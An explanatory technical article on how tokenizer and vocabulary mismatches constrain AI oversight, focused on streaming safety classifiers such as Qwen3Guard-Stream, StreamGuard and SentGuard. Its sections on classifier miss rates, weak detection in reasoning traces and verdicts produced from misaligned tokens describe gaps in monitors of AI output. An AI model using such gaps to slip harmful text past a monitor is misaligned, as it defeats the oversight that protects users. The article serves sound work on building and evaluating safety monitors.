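# How tokenizers, vocabularies and internal representations limit one AI model's oversight of another

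## What one model can see of another

Developers often use one language model to oversee another. The second model may grade the first one's answers, train a smaller model on them, block the dangerous ones, or change an answer's wording as it is generated. The overseer is the model (or small classifier) that monitors, steers, teaches or judges another model, called the overseen model.

The interface is whatever passes between the overseer and the model it oversees. Text is the obvious choice because any language model can read it. But language models compute with numbers, most of which have meaning only relative to one tokenizer (the program that cuts text into pieces) or one network. An overseer that works with these numbers has more information than one that works with the text, provided the two models are compatible.

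### From text to the next token

*Universal Cross-Tokenizer Distillation via Approximate Likelihood Matching* (Minixhofer, Vulić and Ponti, 2025) defines a tokenizer as a vocabulary, which is a fixed list of pieces called tokens, together with a function that maps any text to a sequence of those tokens. Each token has a number, its token id. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, according to *Exploring Large Language Models (LLMs) through interactive Python activities* (2025). It is tiny by current standards, but it shares its basic design, the transformer, with its successors.

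*Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024), a teaching tool that runs GPT-2 in a web browser, uses the phrase "Data visualization empowers". The tokenizer splits these three words into four tokens: "Data", "visualization", "em" and "powers".

The network looks up each token id in a table of vectors and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. In GPT-2 Large each vector has 1,280 numbers, so the phrase enters the network as four lists of 1,280 numbers, which pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector for every token. It compares the query at "powers" with the keys of "powers" and the three tokens before it, and mixes in their values in proportion to how well each key matches the query. The vector at the fourth position can then reflect the whole phrase and not just the fragment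 "powers". A second step transforms each vector separately, and the next layer repeats the process.

A network's activations are the vectors it computes inside its layers. *VISIT* (2023), a paper on tracing information through transformers, indexes them by layer and token, so they can be pictured as a grid with one vector for each token at each layer. Splitting the same text into different tokens therefore gives a different grid.

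Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the keys and values of "Data" stay the same whatever comes after it. A server can store them in a KV cache instead of recomputing them for every new token. In GPT-2 Large, the cache holds one key and one value for each token in each layer, and each consists of 1,280 numbers.

At the top of the stack the network takes the last vector, the one at "powers", and multiplies it by a matrix to get 50,257 scores, one for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities, in the form that *Notes on the Mathematical Structure of GPT LLM Architectures* (2024) gives:

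p(i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. A token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely. The logarithm of p(i) is the token's logprob.

A sampling program then picks one token and appends it to the input, and the loop starts again. A setting called temperature divides the logits before the softmax, which controls how strongly the most likely token dominates. In Cho and colleagues' example of five candidates for one prompt, "visualize" has a probability of 73.27% and "create" 15.69% at a low temperature. At a high temperature, they have 22.26% and 20.61%, so the ranking stays the same but the probabilities are closer together. The tokenizer then turns the chosen tokens' ids back into text, which is usually all that a reader sees.

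### How a vocabulary comes about

Most tokenizers build their vocabularies with byte-pair encoding or a related method. Philip Gage described byte-pair encoding in 1994 as a way to compress files. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it to machine translation, where models with a fixed list of whole words could not handle any word outside the list.

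The procedure begins with single characters and a mark for the end of a word. It counts all neighbouring pairs in the training text, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and counts again. Sennrich and colleagues give a toy example in which "low" occurs five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. Three pairs, all found in "newest" and "widest", tie at nine occurrences. The published code merges the one it counted first, "e" and "s", to make "es". The next four merges produce "est", "est" with the end mark, "lo" and "low". After ten merges the vocabulary has 21 symbols, the 11 it started with plus one per merge. The designer has to choose only the number of merges.

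The tokenizer cuts new text by splitting it into characters and applying the merges it has learned. "Lowest" never occurs in the toy list, but the ten merges still turn it into "low" and "est". "Lower" comes out as "low", "e", "r" and the end mark. Merges learned from another toy list in the same paper, with the words "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider", cut "lower" into "low" and "er". So running one algorithm on two slightly different word lists is enough to produce tokenizers that split "lower" differently. Developers train real tokenizers on different text and choose different vocabulary sizes, and many tokenizers now start from bytes, the units in which computers store text, instead of characters.

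Even with a single tokenizer, the same string can usually be cut into tokens in several ways, each called a segmentation. *No More Retokenization Drift*, a post from the makers of vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, gives the example of "HAVING". A model may write it as "H" and "AVING", while the tokenizer, given the finished word, returns "HAV" and "ING". The tokenizer's own segmentation is called the canonical tokenization. A model can depart from it because it picks one token at a time, and nobody can tell from the text which segmentation it used.

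### One string, two tokenizers

Hugging Face's *Unlocking On-Policy Distillation for Any Model Family* (2025) encodes the string "Hugging Face is awesome!" with two invented tokenizers. Tokenizer A returns the ids 3, 1, 2 and tokenizer B returns 2, 3, 1, 0. The string has 24 characters of one byte each. In the table, "0–12" means that a token starts at byte offset 0 and stops just before offset 12. Each space is grouped with the word that follows it.

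| Position | Token in A | Bytes | Id in A | Token in B | Bytes | Id in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Hugging Face" | 0–12 | 3 | "Hugging" | 0–7 | 2 |
| 2 | " is" | 12–15 | 1 | " Face" | 7–12 | 3 |
| 3 | " awesome!" | 15–24 | 2 | " is" | 12–15 | 1 |
| 4 | (none) | | | " awesome!" | 15–24 | 0 |

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization* that comparing two models' next-token probabilities makes sense only if both sets of probabilities cover the same vocabulary and a given position stands for the same stretch of text in both models. Neither condition holds when the models use different tokenizers, as they do here.

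They call the failure of the vocabulary condition vocabulary mismatch. Model A has a probability for "Hugging Face" as a unit, but model B has no such entry. Matching ids make the problem worse because they look like agreement. For example, id 3 is "Hugging Face" in A and " Face" in B. A program that subtracts B's probability for id 3 from A's will run without an error and return a meaningless number.

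Segmentation mismatch is the failure of the position condition. Position 2 is " is" for model A and " Face" for model B. If the text continued and both tokenizers split the rest the same way, the offset would persist, and position 5 in A would hold what B has at position 6. An offset can also occur when both tokenizers split the text identically. Hugging Face notes that Llama 3's tokenizer puts a start-of-text marker before the first word and Qwen 3's does not, which shifts every later token by one position.

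Byte offsets avoid the position problem, since both token sequences decode to the same 24 bytes. Offsets 0, 12, 15 and 24 are boundaries in both segmentations, and at each of them the two models have read the same text. The boundary at offset 7 exists only in B. A program can therefore align the models at the shared boundaries and treat the text between each consecutive pair as one chunk.

The vocabulary problem is harder to solve. Model B's probability for "Hugging Face" is its probability for "Hugging" times its probability for " Face" after "Hugging". B has already computed both numbers, because the text contains both tokens. For a continuation that the text does not contain, B has computed at most the first factor, and getting the rest requires running the model again. Doing this for every continuation is impossible because, as Minixhofer and colleagues observe, there are infinitely many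 multi-token chunks. It is thus fairly easy to match the probabilities a model gave to the actual text, but matching its probabilities for all the alternatives requires an approximation or some extra assumption.

The overlap between real vocabularies varies widely. Hugging Face measured it by dividing the number of tokens shared by two vocabularies by the number of distinct tokens in both together. Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, two generations from the Chinese company Alibaba, score 0.999974, as the newer tokenizer only adds four tokens. The score is 0.64 for Meta's Llama 3.2 and the Qwen models, and 0.063 for Google's Gemma 3 and Qwen. If shared tokens must also have the same id, both cross-company scores drop to zero. Whether two models belong to the same family, meaning one developer's line of models, is therefore a fair first guide to whether they share a tokenizer, though Hugging Face warns that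 versions within a family can differ too.

### Five interfaces

An overseer can receive five kinds of information from an overseen model. Which kinds it can receive depends on whether its operator has the overseen model's weights, the numbers produced by training. The developer has the weights, as does anyone who downloads an open-weight model. A customer who uses the model through an API, a service that runs it on the provider's machines, gets only what the provider sends back.

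| Interface | What it carries | What the two models must share | Who can normally get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | The words, without the cuts between tokens | A language both can read | Developer, holder of open weights, API customer |
| Token ids | The exact sequence of tokens, cuts included | A tokenizer, or a copy of the other model's tokenizer for converting ids to text | Developer and holder of open weights; API customers seldom |
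| Probabilities | A probability for each token in the vocabulary, at each position | Vocabulary and segmentation, or a method for converting between them | Developer and holder of open weights in full; API customers a few top entries or none |
| Activations | One vector per token and layer | The same network or a close relative, or a learned translation | Developer and holder of open weights |
| KV cache | Keys and values per token and layer | The same network or a close relative, or a learned translation | Developer and holder of open weights |

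Some uses of a model's output depend on token ids as well as text. LMSYS (2026), an open-source AI research group, argues that a trainer updating a model on its own past output must evaluate the exact token sequence the model consumed and produced. Until recently that was awkward even for people running their own models, because the standard programming interface returned only strings. vLLM can now return the ids on request. Microsoft's *Serving LLMs under Agent-lightning*, the manual for a framework that trains AI agents, states that OpenAI's public API returns logprobs but no token ids.

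An API may expose only a small part of a model's token probabilities. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) describes an API that returned the logprob of each output token and of up to five alternatives per position. The limit on alternatives later rose to 20. Sneiderman (2026), in *What Your LLM API Isn't Telling You About Token Probabilities*, compares that with a vocabulary of over 200,000 tokens, which means a customer sees about one entry in ten thousand. OpenAI also lists each token's bytes alongside its logprob, so a customer can work out byte offsets without seeing token ids.

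Newer models often return no probabilities at all. OpenAI's API reference page, *Create chat completion*, warns that the options differ between models, particularly for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. In a forum thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users quote an error message stating that reasoning models do not support logprobs, although one user still got some from GPT-5.1. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced logprobs for Gemini on Google's cloud platform. A developer later complained, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, that the feature worked with Gemini 2.5 Flash but not with the two newer models. The complaints about missing logprobs are users' reports, not statements of policy, and a provider can reverse such a choice at any time. But an overseer that relies on a provider's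 logprobs can stop working when the provider changes models.

Activations and KV caches do not normally leave the provider's machines. OpenAI lets customers mark the end of a stretch of prompt for reuse and choose whether the stored result is kept for at least 30 minutes or at least 12 hours, but this saves computation without giving them anything to inspect. Even someone with full access to two separately trained networks would have trouble comparing their internal vectors. Different tokenizers still encode the same bytes, but nothing in training makes the 300th number in one network's vectors stand for the same thing as the 300th number in the other's. The networks' layers may also differ in number and width.

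Text-only oversight, in which the overseer sees only what the overseen model reads and writes, requires neither a shared vocabulary nor a shared network, but it misses whatever the text leaves out. Logit-level oversight, which reads or changes next-token probabilities, relies on a shared vocabulary, and methods that use activations or KV caches rely on a shared network. Papers and products do not always state these requirements, since a developer who tests a method on models from a single family may never run into them. When a requirement isn't met, the program sometimes stops with an error, which is harmless. But a token id from one vocabulary is often valid in another, and a network will accept any vector of the right length, so an overseer can also keep producing verdicts from input that no longer means what its designers assumed.

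## A safety classifier that reads another model's tokens as they are produced

Chat services usually display an answer while the model is still writing it. If a safety classifier needs the complete answer, the operator must either hold the text back until the classifier has finished, or display it and risk a user reading something harmful first. A streaming classifier avoids this choice by judging the answer repeatedly as it grows.

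Qwen3Guard-Stream, which Alibaba's Qwen team released in 2025, receives the overseen model's token ids one at a time and returns a verdict after each. This method is fast, but it makes the classifier depend on one tokenizer. Two later designs reduce this dependence, one by attaching its training labels to text and the other by waiting for the end of each sentence.

### One verdict per token

Qwen (2025), in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, describes two kinds of classifier built on Qwen3 language models, each in sizes of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Qwen3Guard-Gen reads a finished prompt or response and writes its verdict as text. Qwen3Guard-Stream writes nothing. It runs the Qwen3 network over the conversation, takes the top layer's vector for the current token, and passes it to two small classifiers called heads, one for the user's prompt and one for the response. If h is that vector,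 the response head computes

x = LayerNorm(W₁h), p = softmax(W₂x)

where training sets the matrices W₁ and W₂, and LayerNorm rescales the vector to a standard size. The result p holds three probabilities, for "safe", "controversial" and "unsafe". Controversial content is content whose harmfulness depends on the context or on whose rules apply. An operator can count it as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode). A further softmax names the kind of harm, such as violence or self-harm. All these vectors belong to the classifier's own network, so it needs nothing from inside the overseen model except the tokens.

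Training such a head requires a label for every token, but people seldom agree on the exact token at which an answer turns harmful. Qwen therefore produced the labels automatically. For each token of a harmful response, several language models continued the text from that point, and Qwen3Guard-Gen judged the completed responses. If at least 85% of these sampled continuations, called rollouts, were judged unsafe or controversial, the token became a candidate. Rollouts alone tend to flag tokens too early, because a language model can drift into harmful text from a harmless opening. So a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, also judged the text up to that token, with instructions not to guess what would follow. The first token flagged by both methods marks the boundary. All tokens before it are labelled safe, and the rest get the label of the whole response.

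In the evaluation, Qwen counted a response as flagged only if the classifier flagged two tokens in a row, which suppresses isolated errors.

A classifier loses some accuracy when it judges a response before the response is complete. Qwen measured the loss with F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct and the share of harmful items that the classifier flags, here on a scale from 0 to 100. On English responses, the 8B model scores 83.9 when it reads whole responses and 81.1 when it streams. The 4B model falls from 83.7 to 81.8 and the 0.6B model from 82.0 to 79.2. Qwen puts the average loss at around two points and attributes it to the partial context and the simpler token-level head. *FreoStream* (2026), a later streaming design, defines the task in the same way, with one verdict and one decision to continue or block per token, and also identifies the missing future tokens as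 the main handicap.

The advantage of the streaming version is that it needs less computation. Qwen imitated streaming with Qwen3Guard-Gen by cutting responses into 32-token pieces and resubmitting everything written so far whenever a new piece arrived. A response of 1,024 tokens then takes 32 passes, which process 16,896 response tokens in total. The streaming version reads each token once and keeps its intermediate results, so its running time grows almost in proportion to the length of the response.

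Human annotators marked the first harmful sentence in 813 responses, and in about 86% of cases Qwen3Guard-Stream's first flag fell inside that sentence. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) reused the same responses in *Predict, Don't React* and report that the marked sentence is the very first one in 91% of them. A classifier that flagged every response at its second token would therefore score about 91%. Qwen3Guard-Stream did not get its result that way, since the 8B model in strict mode raised a false alarm on only 4.6% of a set of harmless responses that share vocabulary with harmful requests. But the test contains few responses that start well and turn harmful later, which should be the hardest for a streaming classifier.

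The classifier did worse on the traces that reasoning models write before answering. In 569 samples that included a trace, it caught the unsafe content within the first 128 tokens about 66.8% of the time. Because 128 tokens is roughly a hundred English words, a much looser target than a single sentence, the gap in performance is probably larger than the two percentages suggest. Qwen attributes the weaker results to the informal and unstructured style of the traces.

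Qwen also tested whether the flags are useful for intervening by connecting the 4B classifier to CARE, a program that rolls back the text after a flag and has the overseen model, here Qwen3-4B, try again. CARE used a buffer of 40 tokens and allowed at most five retries. On a test set of mostly harmful prompts, the share of safe responses, as classified by Qwen3-235B, rose from 47.5% to 85.7% without reasoning and from 43.8% to 72.0% with reasoning. The shares were higher throughout when classified by WildGuard, which is from outside the Qwen family, but the improvement was also large. Users had to wait for an average of 70 extra tokens without reasoning and 101 with reasoning.

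### Re-tokenizing a live stream

In the CARE experiment, the two models had the same tokenizer. According to Qwen's model card for the 8B version, the classifier takes token ids and is best suited to models that share Qwen3's tokenizer. With any other model, the operator must re-tokenize the text into Qwen3's vocabulary and feed in the new tokens incrementally. Otherwise, the classifier would read the ids as different text.

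Converting a finished text is easy, but converting a live stream is harder because the last few characters may belong to a token that has not fully arrived. As noted, GPT-2's tokenizer splits "empowers" into "em" and "powers". Suppose the classifier's vocabulary contains both pieces as well as "empowers" as a single token, and the overseen model writes "empowers users".

| New token from the overseen model | Classifier's tokens for the text so far | If the classifier waits | If it judges provisionally |
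|---|---|---|---|
| "em" | "em" | No verdict | Verdict on "em" |
| "powers" | "empowers" | No verdict, as the word may continue | Discards "em", gives a verdict on "empowers" |
| " users" | "empowers", " users" | Verdict on "empowers" | Keeps "empowers", gives a verdict on " users" |

The simpler policy is for the classifier to wait until a word is complete. Many tokenizers split text at spaces before merging anything, so the space before "users" shows that "empowers" is complete. By then the overseen model has written two more tokens after "em". If the service displays each token immediately, the user has already read the word. The service can instead hold text back until the classifier has judged it, which delays the same text by a token or two.

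A provisional verdict comes sooner but takes more work. When "powers" arrives, the classifier has to remove the keys and values for "em" from its KV cache and process "empowers" in the same position. It has also judged "em", a fragment that its own tokenizer would not have produced from the finished text. If the classifier flags "em" and then "empowers", counting these as two consecutive flags would defeat the purpose of requiring two in a row, because both flags judge the same word.

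The operator could also leave "em" in place and append "powers" as a separate token. This avoids any revision, but the classifier then reads a segmentation that its tokenizer would never return for that text, which can alter a model's behaviour. A character outside the basic Latin alphabet takes several bytes, so in a tokenizer that starts from bytes, a token can end partway through a character. The operator must then wait for the remaining bytes, because an incomplete character is not valid text and cannot be converted.

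Berglund and van der Merwe (2023), in *Formalizing BPE Tokenization*, proved that a classifier's wait is always finite for byte-pair encoding, provided that the merge rules are in a proper order, as rules learned from text are. With n merge rules, new text can change at most the last n tokens. They also constructed a case that reaches this limit. In this case, the rules, in order of priority, merge "c" with "d", then "b" with "cd", then "a" with "bcd". The text "abc" is three tokens because no rule applies. Adding a "d" makes all three rules apply in turn, leaving the single token "abcd". The documentation of a tokenizer library on docs.rs warns programmers that appending text can lower the token count.

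GPT-2 has about 50,000 merge rules, so a limit equal to the number of rules has no practical use. Berglund and van der Merwe call it very loose for realistic vocabularies and expect long chains of changes to be rare. An operator needs a program that can identify which tokens are final at each moment. Standard tokenizers were not built for this, and GitHub's *So many tokens, so little time* says that even the fastest common ones are not incremental.

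*Incremental BPE Tokenization* (Jiang and Gong, 2026) provides such a program. In byte-pair encoding, removing tokens from the end of a correct tokenization leaves the correct tokenization of the remaining text. After each new byte, the program therefore only has to find the last token of the text so far, and it can look up the earlier tokens in its stored results. An option called eager output releases a token as soon as no possible continuation could change it, which is the waiting policy in the table. This option lowers the tokenizer's throughput by about 10%. The program works with Qwen3's tokenizer, but normalizing the text and splitting it into words, which happen before merging, still require complete input.

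Qwen's accuracy figures do not measure how well this works in practice. Benchmarks store responses as text, so a tester can tokenize each response in full and then feed in the tokens one by one, as the sample code on the model card does. Each token boundary then already reflects the text that follows it, so the classifier never receives a provisional token.

### Labels attached to text instead of tokens

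The tokenizer also matters in training. Qwen's labels mark a boundary by its position in a sequence of Qwen3 tokens, and positions do not carry over to another tokenizer. Kavumba and colleagues, at the company SB Intuitions, give this as one reason for designing StreamGuard, which they published in April 2026. The difficulty is modest, since byte offsets could carry a boundary into another tokenizer with an error of no more than one token. A more important difference is that StreamGuard's labels estimate how harmful the rest of the response is likely to be, rather than marking a boundary.

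Let x be the prompt and y₁…y_t the response so far. A judge O gives any completed response a score between 0 (safe) and 1 (harmful). The target is the expected score over the possible continuations c:

V(x, y₁…y_t) = E[ O(x, y₁…y_t + c) ]

Nobody can compute this expectation exactly, so Kavumba and colleagues estimated it from M rollouts c₁…c_M:

v_t = (1/M) Σ_m O(x, y₁…y_t + c_m)

They drew four rollouts from each of four models, Llama 3 8B and 70B and Qwen2.5 7B and 72B, so M is 16. If the judge scored twelve of the completed responses 1 and the other four 0, the label would be 0.75. Their example is a response that begins "To build a bomb, first you must". It contains no instructions yet, so a classifier trained on boundaries may pass it, but most continuations would be harmful, so the future-risk label is high. An opening such as "The" gets a low label even when the response it came from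 turned out to be harmful, because most responses that begin that way are not.

The classifier is a language model with one linear layer on top, which turns the vector at each token into a risk between 0 and 1. Training pushes this risk towards v_t, or towards the true label at the end of the response. By default, a risk above 0.5 counts as a flag, and the classifier again needs two flags in a row.

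Each label applies to a stretch of text, so another model can use it after splitting that text with its own tokenizer. Kavumba and colleagues built their labels with Llama 3's tokenizer and trained Gemma and Qwen models on them. In the table, a flag is "on time" if it comes no later than the end of the first harmful sentence. The false alarms are on harmless responses that resemble harmful ones. All columns except F1 are percentages.

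| StreamGuard model | Labels | Output F1 | On time | Late | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-1B | Native | 80.2 | 92.9 | 1.6 | 5.5 | 6.3 |
| Gemma3-1B | Transferred | 81.3 | 92.3 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 5.2 |
| Gemma3-0.3B | Transferred | 75.3 | 91.3 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 11.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Transferred | 80.1 | 92.3 | 3.8 | 3.9 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Transferred | 79.4 | 92.3 | 3.0 | 4.7 | 7.2 |

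Gemma3-1B did slightly better with borrowed labels than Llama3-1B did with its own. It missed fewer harmful responses, though it caught more of them late. The smallest Gemma model did clearly worse, which Kavumba and colleagues attribute to its limited capacity. The labels evidently still work with a different tokenizer. It is less clear whether they become less effective, because the base model changed too, and Gemma3-1B may simply be better suited to this task. Measuring any loss would require training the same Gemma model twice, once on labels built at its own token positions and once on the borrowed ones.

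The comparison with Qwen3Guard-Stream is even harder to interpret. At 8B, StreamGuard has an output F1 of 81.9, against 80.4 for Qwen's classifier in strict mode, and misses 4.9% of harmful responses instead of 7.9%. But the two differ in training target, training data and base model as well as in how they attach their labels, so the gain cannot be credited to the interface. The F1 advantage also disappears at the next size down, where StreamGuard's 3B model and Qwen's 4B model both score 81.0. Qwen3Guard-8B in strict mode scored StreamGuard's rollouts, so StreamGuard learned much of what to treat as harmful from a model related to the classifier it outperforms. The timing test also comes from Qwen.

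One detail of the timing test is relevant to live re-tokenization. To compare all classifiers at the same points in the text, Kavumba and colleagues advanced the text one Qwen token at a time and skipped any step that ended in the middle of a character. The Llama and Gemma classifiers therefore judged text divided by another model's tokenizer, much as they would when overseeing a Qwen model, and still flagged 91% to 93% of the harmful responses on time. Because the target was the end of a sentence, the test would rarely have revealed a delay of a token or two, but such a delay would not matter much for most purposes.

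Portable labels still depend on the models that wrote the rollouts. With rollouts from Qwen2.5 7B alone, StreamGuard's 8B model flagged 85.9% of harmful responses on time. With rollouts from Llama 3 8B alone, it flagged 93.8%, with a few more false alarms. This follows from the formula, in which the risk of an unfinished sentence depends on which model will finish it. If the overseen model would have refused halfway through, or is more prone to harmful output than the four in the pool, its true risk differs from the risk in the labels. Boundary labels are less affected because Qwen's second judge assessed only the text already written.

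### Waiting for the end of the sentence

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), at Fudan University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, argue in *SentGuard* that single tokens carry too little meaning for a stable judgement. Their system buffers the overseen model's output, cuts it at punctuation marks instead of checking every token, and sends the classifier the response up to the latest cut. The user sees a chunk only after the classifier has approved it. The overseen model writes the next chunk during this check, so the display runs about one sentence behind.

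This arrangement nearly eliminates the tokenizer problem, because the classifier receives text and tokenizes it with its own vocabulary, and a punctuation mark is usually a safe place to split the text. It also lets ordinary chat models serve as classifiers. Yu and colleagues tried GPT-5.5 without special training. It caught many harmful responses early but raised false alarms on 7% to 29% of the safe ones, depending on the benchmark.

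SentGuard, a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B model, caught 90.5% of harmful responses within their first two sentences, averaged over five benchmarks, with false alarms on 7.41% of safe responses. The averages for Qwen3Guard-Stream 8B, calculated from the paper's results, are 69.6% and 9.3%. One of the five benchmarks comes from the same paper and was built in the same way as SentGuard's training data. Without that benchmark, SentGuard's lead in detection shrinks from 21 percentage points to 13. The measure also counts sentences from the start of the response instead of from where the harm begins, so a classifier gets credit for flagging a harmful response whose first two sentences are still harmless.

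As with StreamGuard, the training examples seem to matter more than what passes between the models, and sentence timing is probably not the main reason for the lead. When Yu and colleagues trained the same model only on complete responses and then used it sentence by sentence, it caught 61.3% of harmful responses within two sentences on the WildGuardTest benchmark. Adding unfinished responses to the training data raised this to 88.7%.

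The delay is small under the conditions Yu and colleagues simulated. Their average response has 160 tokens in 16 chunks, and each check takes 36 milliseconds. At 160 tokens per second, the overseen model generates a chunk in 62.5 milliseconds, so every check but the last finishes while the model is writing the next chunk, and the total delay is 36 milliseconds. Pausing the model for every check would delay the response by 576 milliseconds. At 320 tokens per second, each check takes slightly longer than generating a chunk, and the total delay grows to 102.5 milliseconds.

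A token-level classifier has less time for each verdict. Kavumba and colleagues measured 9.5 milliseconds per verdict for their 8B model on an Nvidia H100 chip, while Llama 3 8B takes 9.8 milliseconds to write a token, so on average the verdict arrives just before the next token. That leaves no time to judge a provisional token and then its replacement. An operator with mismatched tokenizers would therefore have to wait for settled tokens, use a smaller classifier or oversee a slower model. Llama 3 70B takes 99.2 milliseconds per token, which leaves time to judge several revisions.

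Classifiers that work from a model's internal states, such as *PGuard* (2026), can avoid running a second large network, but a classifier trained on one network's activations does not work on another's. For classifiers that read tokens or text, a mismatch is much easier to fix. Holding back two or three tokens is usually enough for a token boundary to settle, and SentGuard already holds back about ten. A shared tokenizer helps most when an operator insists on displaying each token as soon as it is produced. Even then, Qwen3Guard-Stream lets the first harmful token through because it reacts only after two consecutive flags.

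## When the same text is cut into different tokens

Qwen3Guard-Stream needs re-tokenized text when it oversees a model with a different tokenizer. But even an overseer with the same tokenizer as the overseen model can get different tokens if it receives text rather than tokens, because decoding removes the record of how the overseen model split the text.

### Six ways to write "lower"

Suppose a vocabulary contains the letters "l", "o", "w", "e" and "r" and the longer tokens "lo", "low" and "er". There are three ways to cut "low" and two to cut "er". No token spans the "w" and the "e", so "lower" has 3 × 2 = 6 segmentations.

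| Tokens used for "low" | With "er" whole | With "er" split |
|---|---|---|
| One | low / er | low / e / r |
| Two | lo / w / er | lo / w / e / r |
| Three | l / o / w / er | l / o / w / e / r |

A tokenizer that has learned to merge "l" with "o", "lo" with "w" and "e" with "r" always splits "lower" into "low" and "er", so this is the canonical tokenization. Its vocabulary allows six segmentations of the word, including this one, and the number grows exponentially with the length of the text. Ten copies of "lower" without spaces between them have 6¹⁰ segmentations, or about 60 million.

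Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* that, with a real vocabulary, even "Hello, world" has hundreds of possible tokenizations. The canonical one, which the tokenizer produces, is not always the obvious choice. GPT-2's tokenizer cuts "Thing" into "T" and "hing", although its vocabulary also contains "Th" and "ing". In some scripts, text has few alternative tokenizations. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) found in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* that many Armenian sentences have only one valid tokenization in Qwen3's vocabulary, because the tokenizer already cuts Armenian almost as finely as possible.

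Let enc be the function that turns text into tokens and dec the function that turns tokens back into text. A token sequence s is canonical exactly when

enc(dec(s)) = s

An overseer with the same tokenizer also processes the left side when it receives text, so it gets the same tokens as the overseen model only if that model's tokens were canonical.

Developers tokenize training text with enc, so a model learns almost entirely from canonical sequences. The main exception is training on the model's own output, which can contain non-canonical tokens.

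### How often models write non-canonical tokens

*Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models depart from the canonical tokenization. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B translated, spell-checked and rephrased short Wikipedia texts, with 100 samples per prompt. The table gives the percentage of outputs with non-canonical tokenization.

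| Output language | Translation: Llama / Qwen | Spell checking: Llama / Qwen | Rephrasing: Llama / Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | (not applicable) | 5.5 / 8.6 | 0.2 / 0.7 |
| German | 6.1 / 17.6 | 10.4 / 19.0 | 5.7 / 4.9 |
| Turkish | 27.6 / 44.4 | 26.8 / 33.4 | 17.0 / 17.0 |
| Swahili | 18.6 / 37.2 | 17.4 / 19.4 | 10.3 / 18.0 |

Departures from the canonical tokenization can be small. Qwen2.5 7B produced the same German sentence in 26 tokens and in 28, and the two versions differed only in how it split "südöstlichen" and "Brasilien". But Chatzi and colleagues proved that after even one departure, no later token can make the sequence canonical again under byte-pair encoding and two other common methods.

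Long outputs are therefore more likely to be non-canonical. If a model had a 0.1% chance of departing from the canonical tokenization at each token, about 2% of 20-token outputs would be non-canonical, but 39% of 500-token outputs would be. Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* that the canonical tokenization carries nearly all of a text's probability. The effect of length may be why the rates in the table look high by comparison.

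How a model splits a word into tokens also affects what it writes next. When GPT-4o mini split a word in a non-canonical way in a long German translation, it split every later occurrence of that word the same way in 88% of cases. Anyone who reads only the text cannot see this pattern.

The evidence is mixed on whether larger models produce non-canonical token sequences less often. Vieira and colleagues estimated how much six models' predictions would improve if non-canonical sequences were ruled out, and this improvement can be converted into the share of unprompted outputs that are canonical from start to end. That share is roughly 27%, 26% and 44% for the small, medium and large versions of GPT-2, and 35%, 55% and 38% for Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The largest of the three GPT-2 models has the highest share in its family, but the largest Llama model has a lower share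 than the middle one. These figures are rough because the test for canonicality occasionally made mistakes.

Commercial models seem to produce non-canonical tokens less often than the two open models that Chatzi and colleagues tested. The researchers detected such tokens in fewer than 1% of German outputs from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, though they could only compare token counts, which misses some cases. But GPT-5 mini returned identical texts with different token counts for at least 7% of the Turkish and Swahili prompts. The comparison is weak evidence about the effect of size, because the companies do not publish these models' sizes and the models' training also differs. Geh and colleagues did not have the resources to test larger models.

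### What a different segmentation changes

Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026), in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, measured how much the cuts matter to a model that reads the text. They took a sentence in some segmentation t, kept everything around it canonical, and recorded how hard a fixed continuation y was to predict:

f(t) = −log P(y | t and its context)

The unit is the nat, and a rise of 1 nat means the continuation is about 2.7 times less likely. The smallest possible change is to split one token in two. Wolf and colleagues tried all 526 such splits in twenty sentences on the base version (without chat training) of the open model OLMo 2 7B.

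Most splits had little effect. The median rise was 0.11 nats, which lowers the continuation's probability by about a tenth, and 39% of splits made the continuation easier to predict. But in "The river had carved a deep canyon over", splitting "river" into "riv" and "er" added 4.02 nats, which makes the continuation about 56 times less likely. Wikipedia prose gave similar results to the constructed sentences, while code was more sensitive, with a median rise of 0.29 nats.

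They then made up to 20 successive splits in each of 16 sentences, repeating this in 50 random orders per sentence. The continuation became harder to predict in every sentence, but at very different rates. A rise common to all sentences accounted for 36% of the variation, while 43% depended on the sentence and 21% on which tokens were split. The number of splits alone is therefore a poor predictor of their effect. Developers also can't test the base model and assume that the chat version is sensitive in the same places, because fine-tuning changed most of the pattern in all three model families examined.

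Models can still recover much of the meaning. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked two versions of Llama 3.1 8B to repeat words split into non-standard tokens, and both succeeded more than 90% of the time. But the models could not tell these words from misspelled ones, so they apparently process an unusual segmentation as if it were a typing error.

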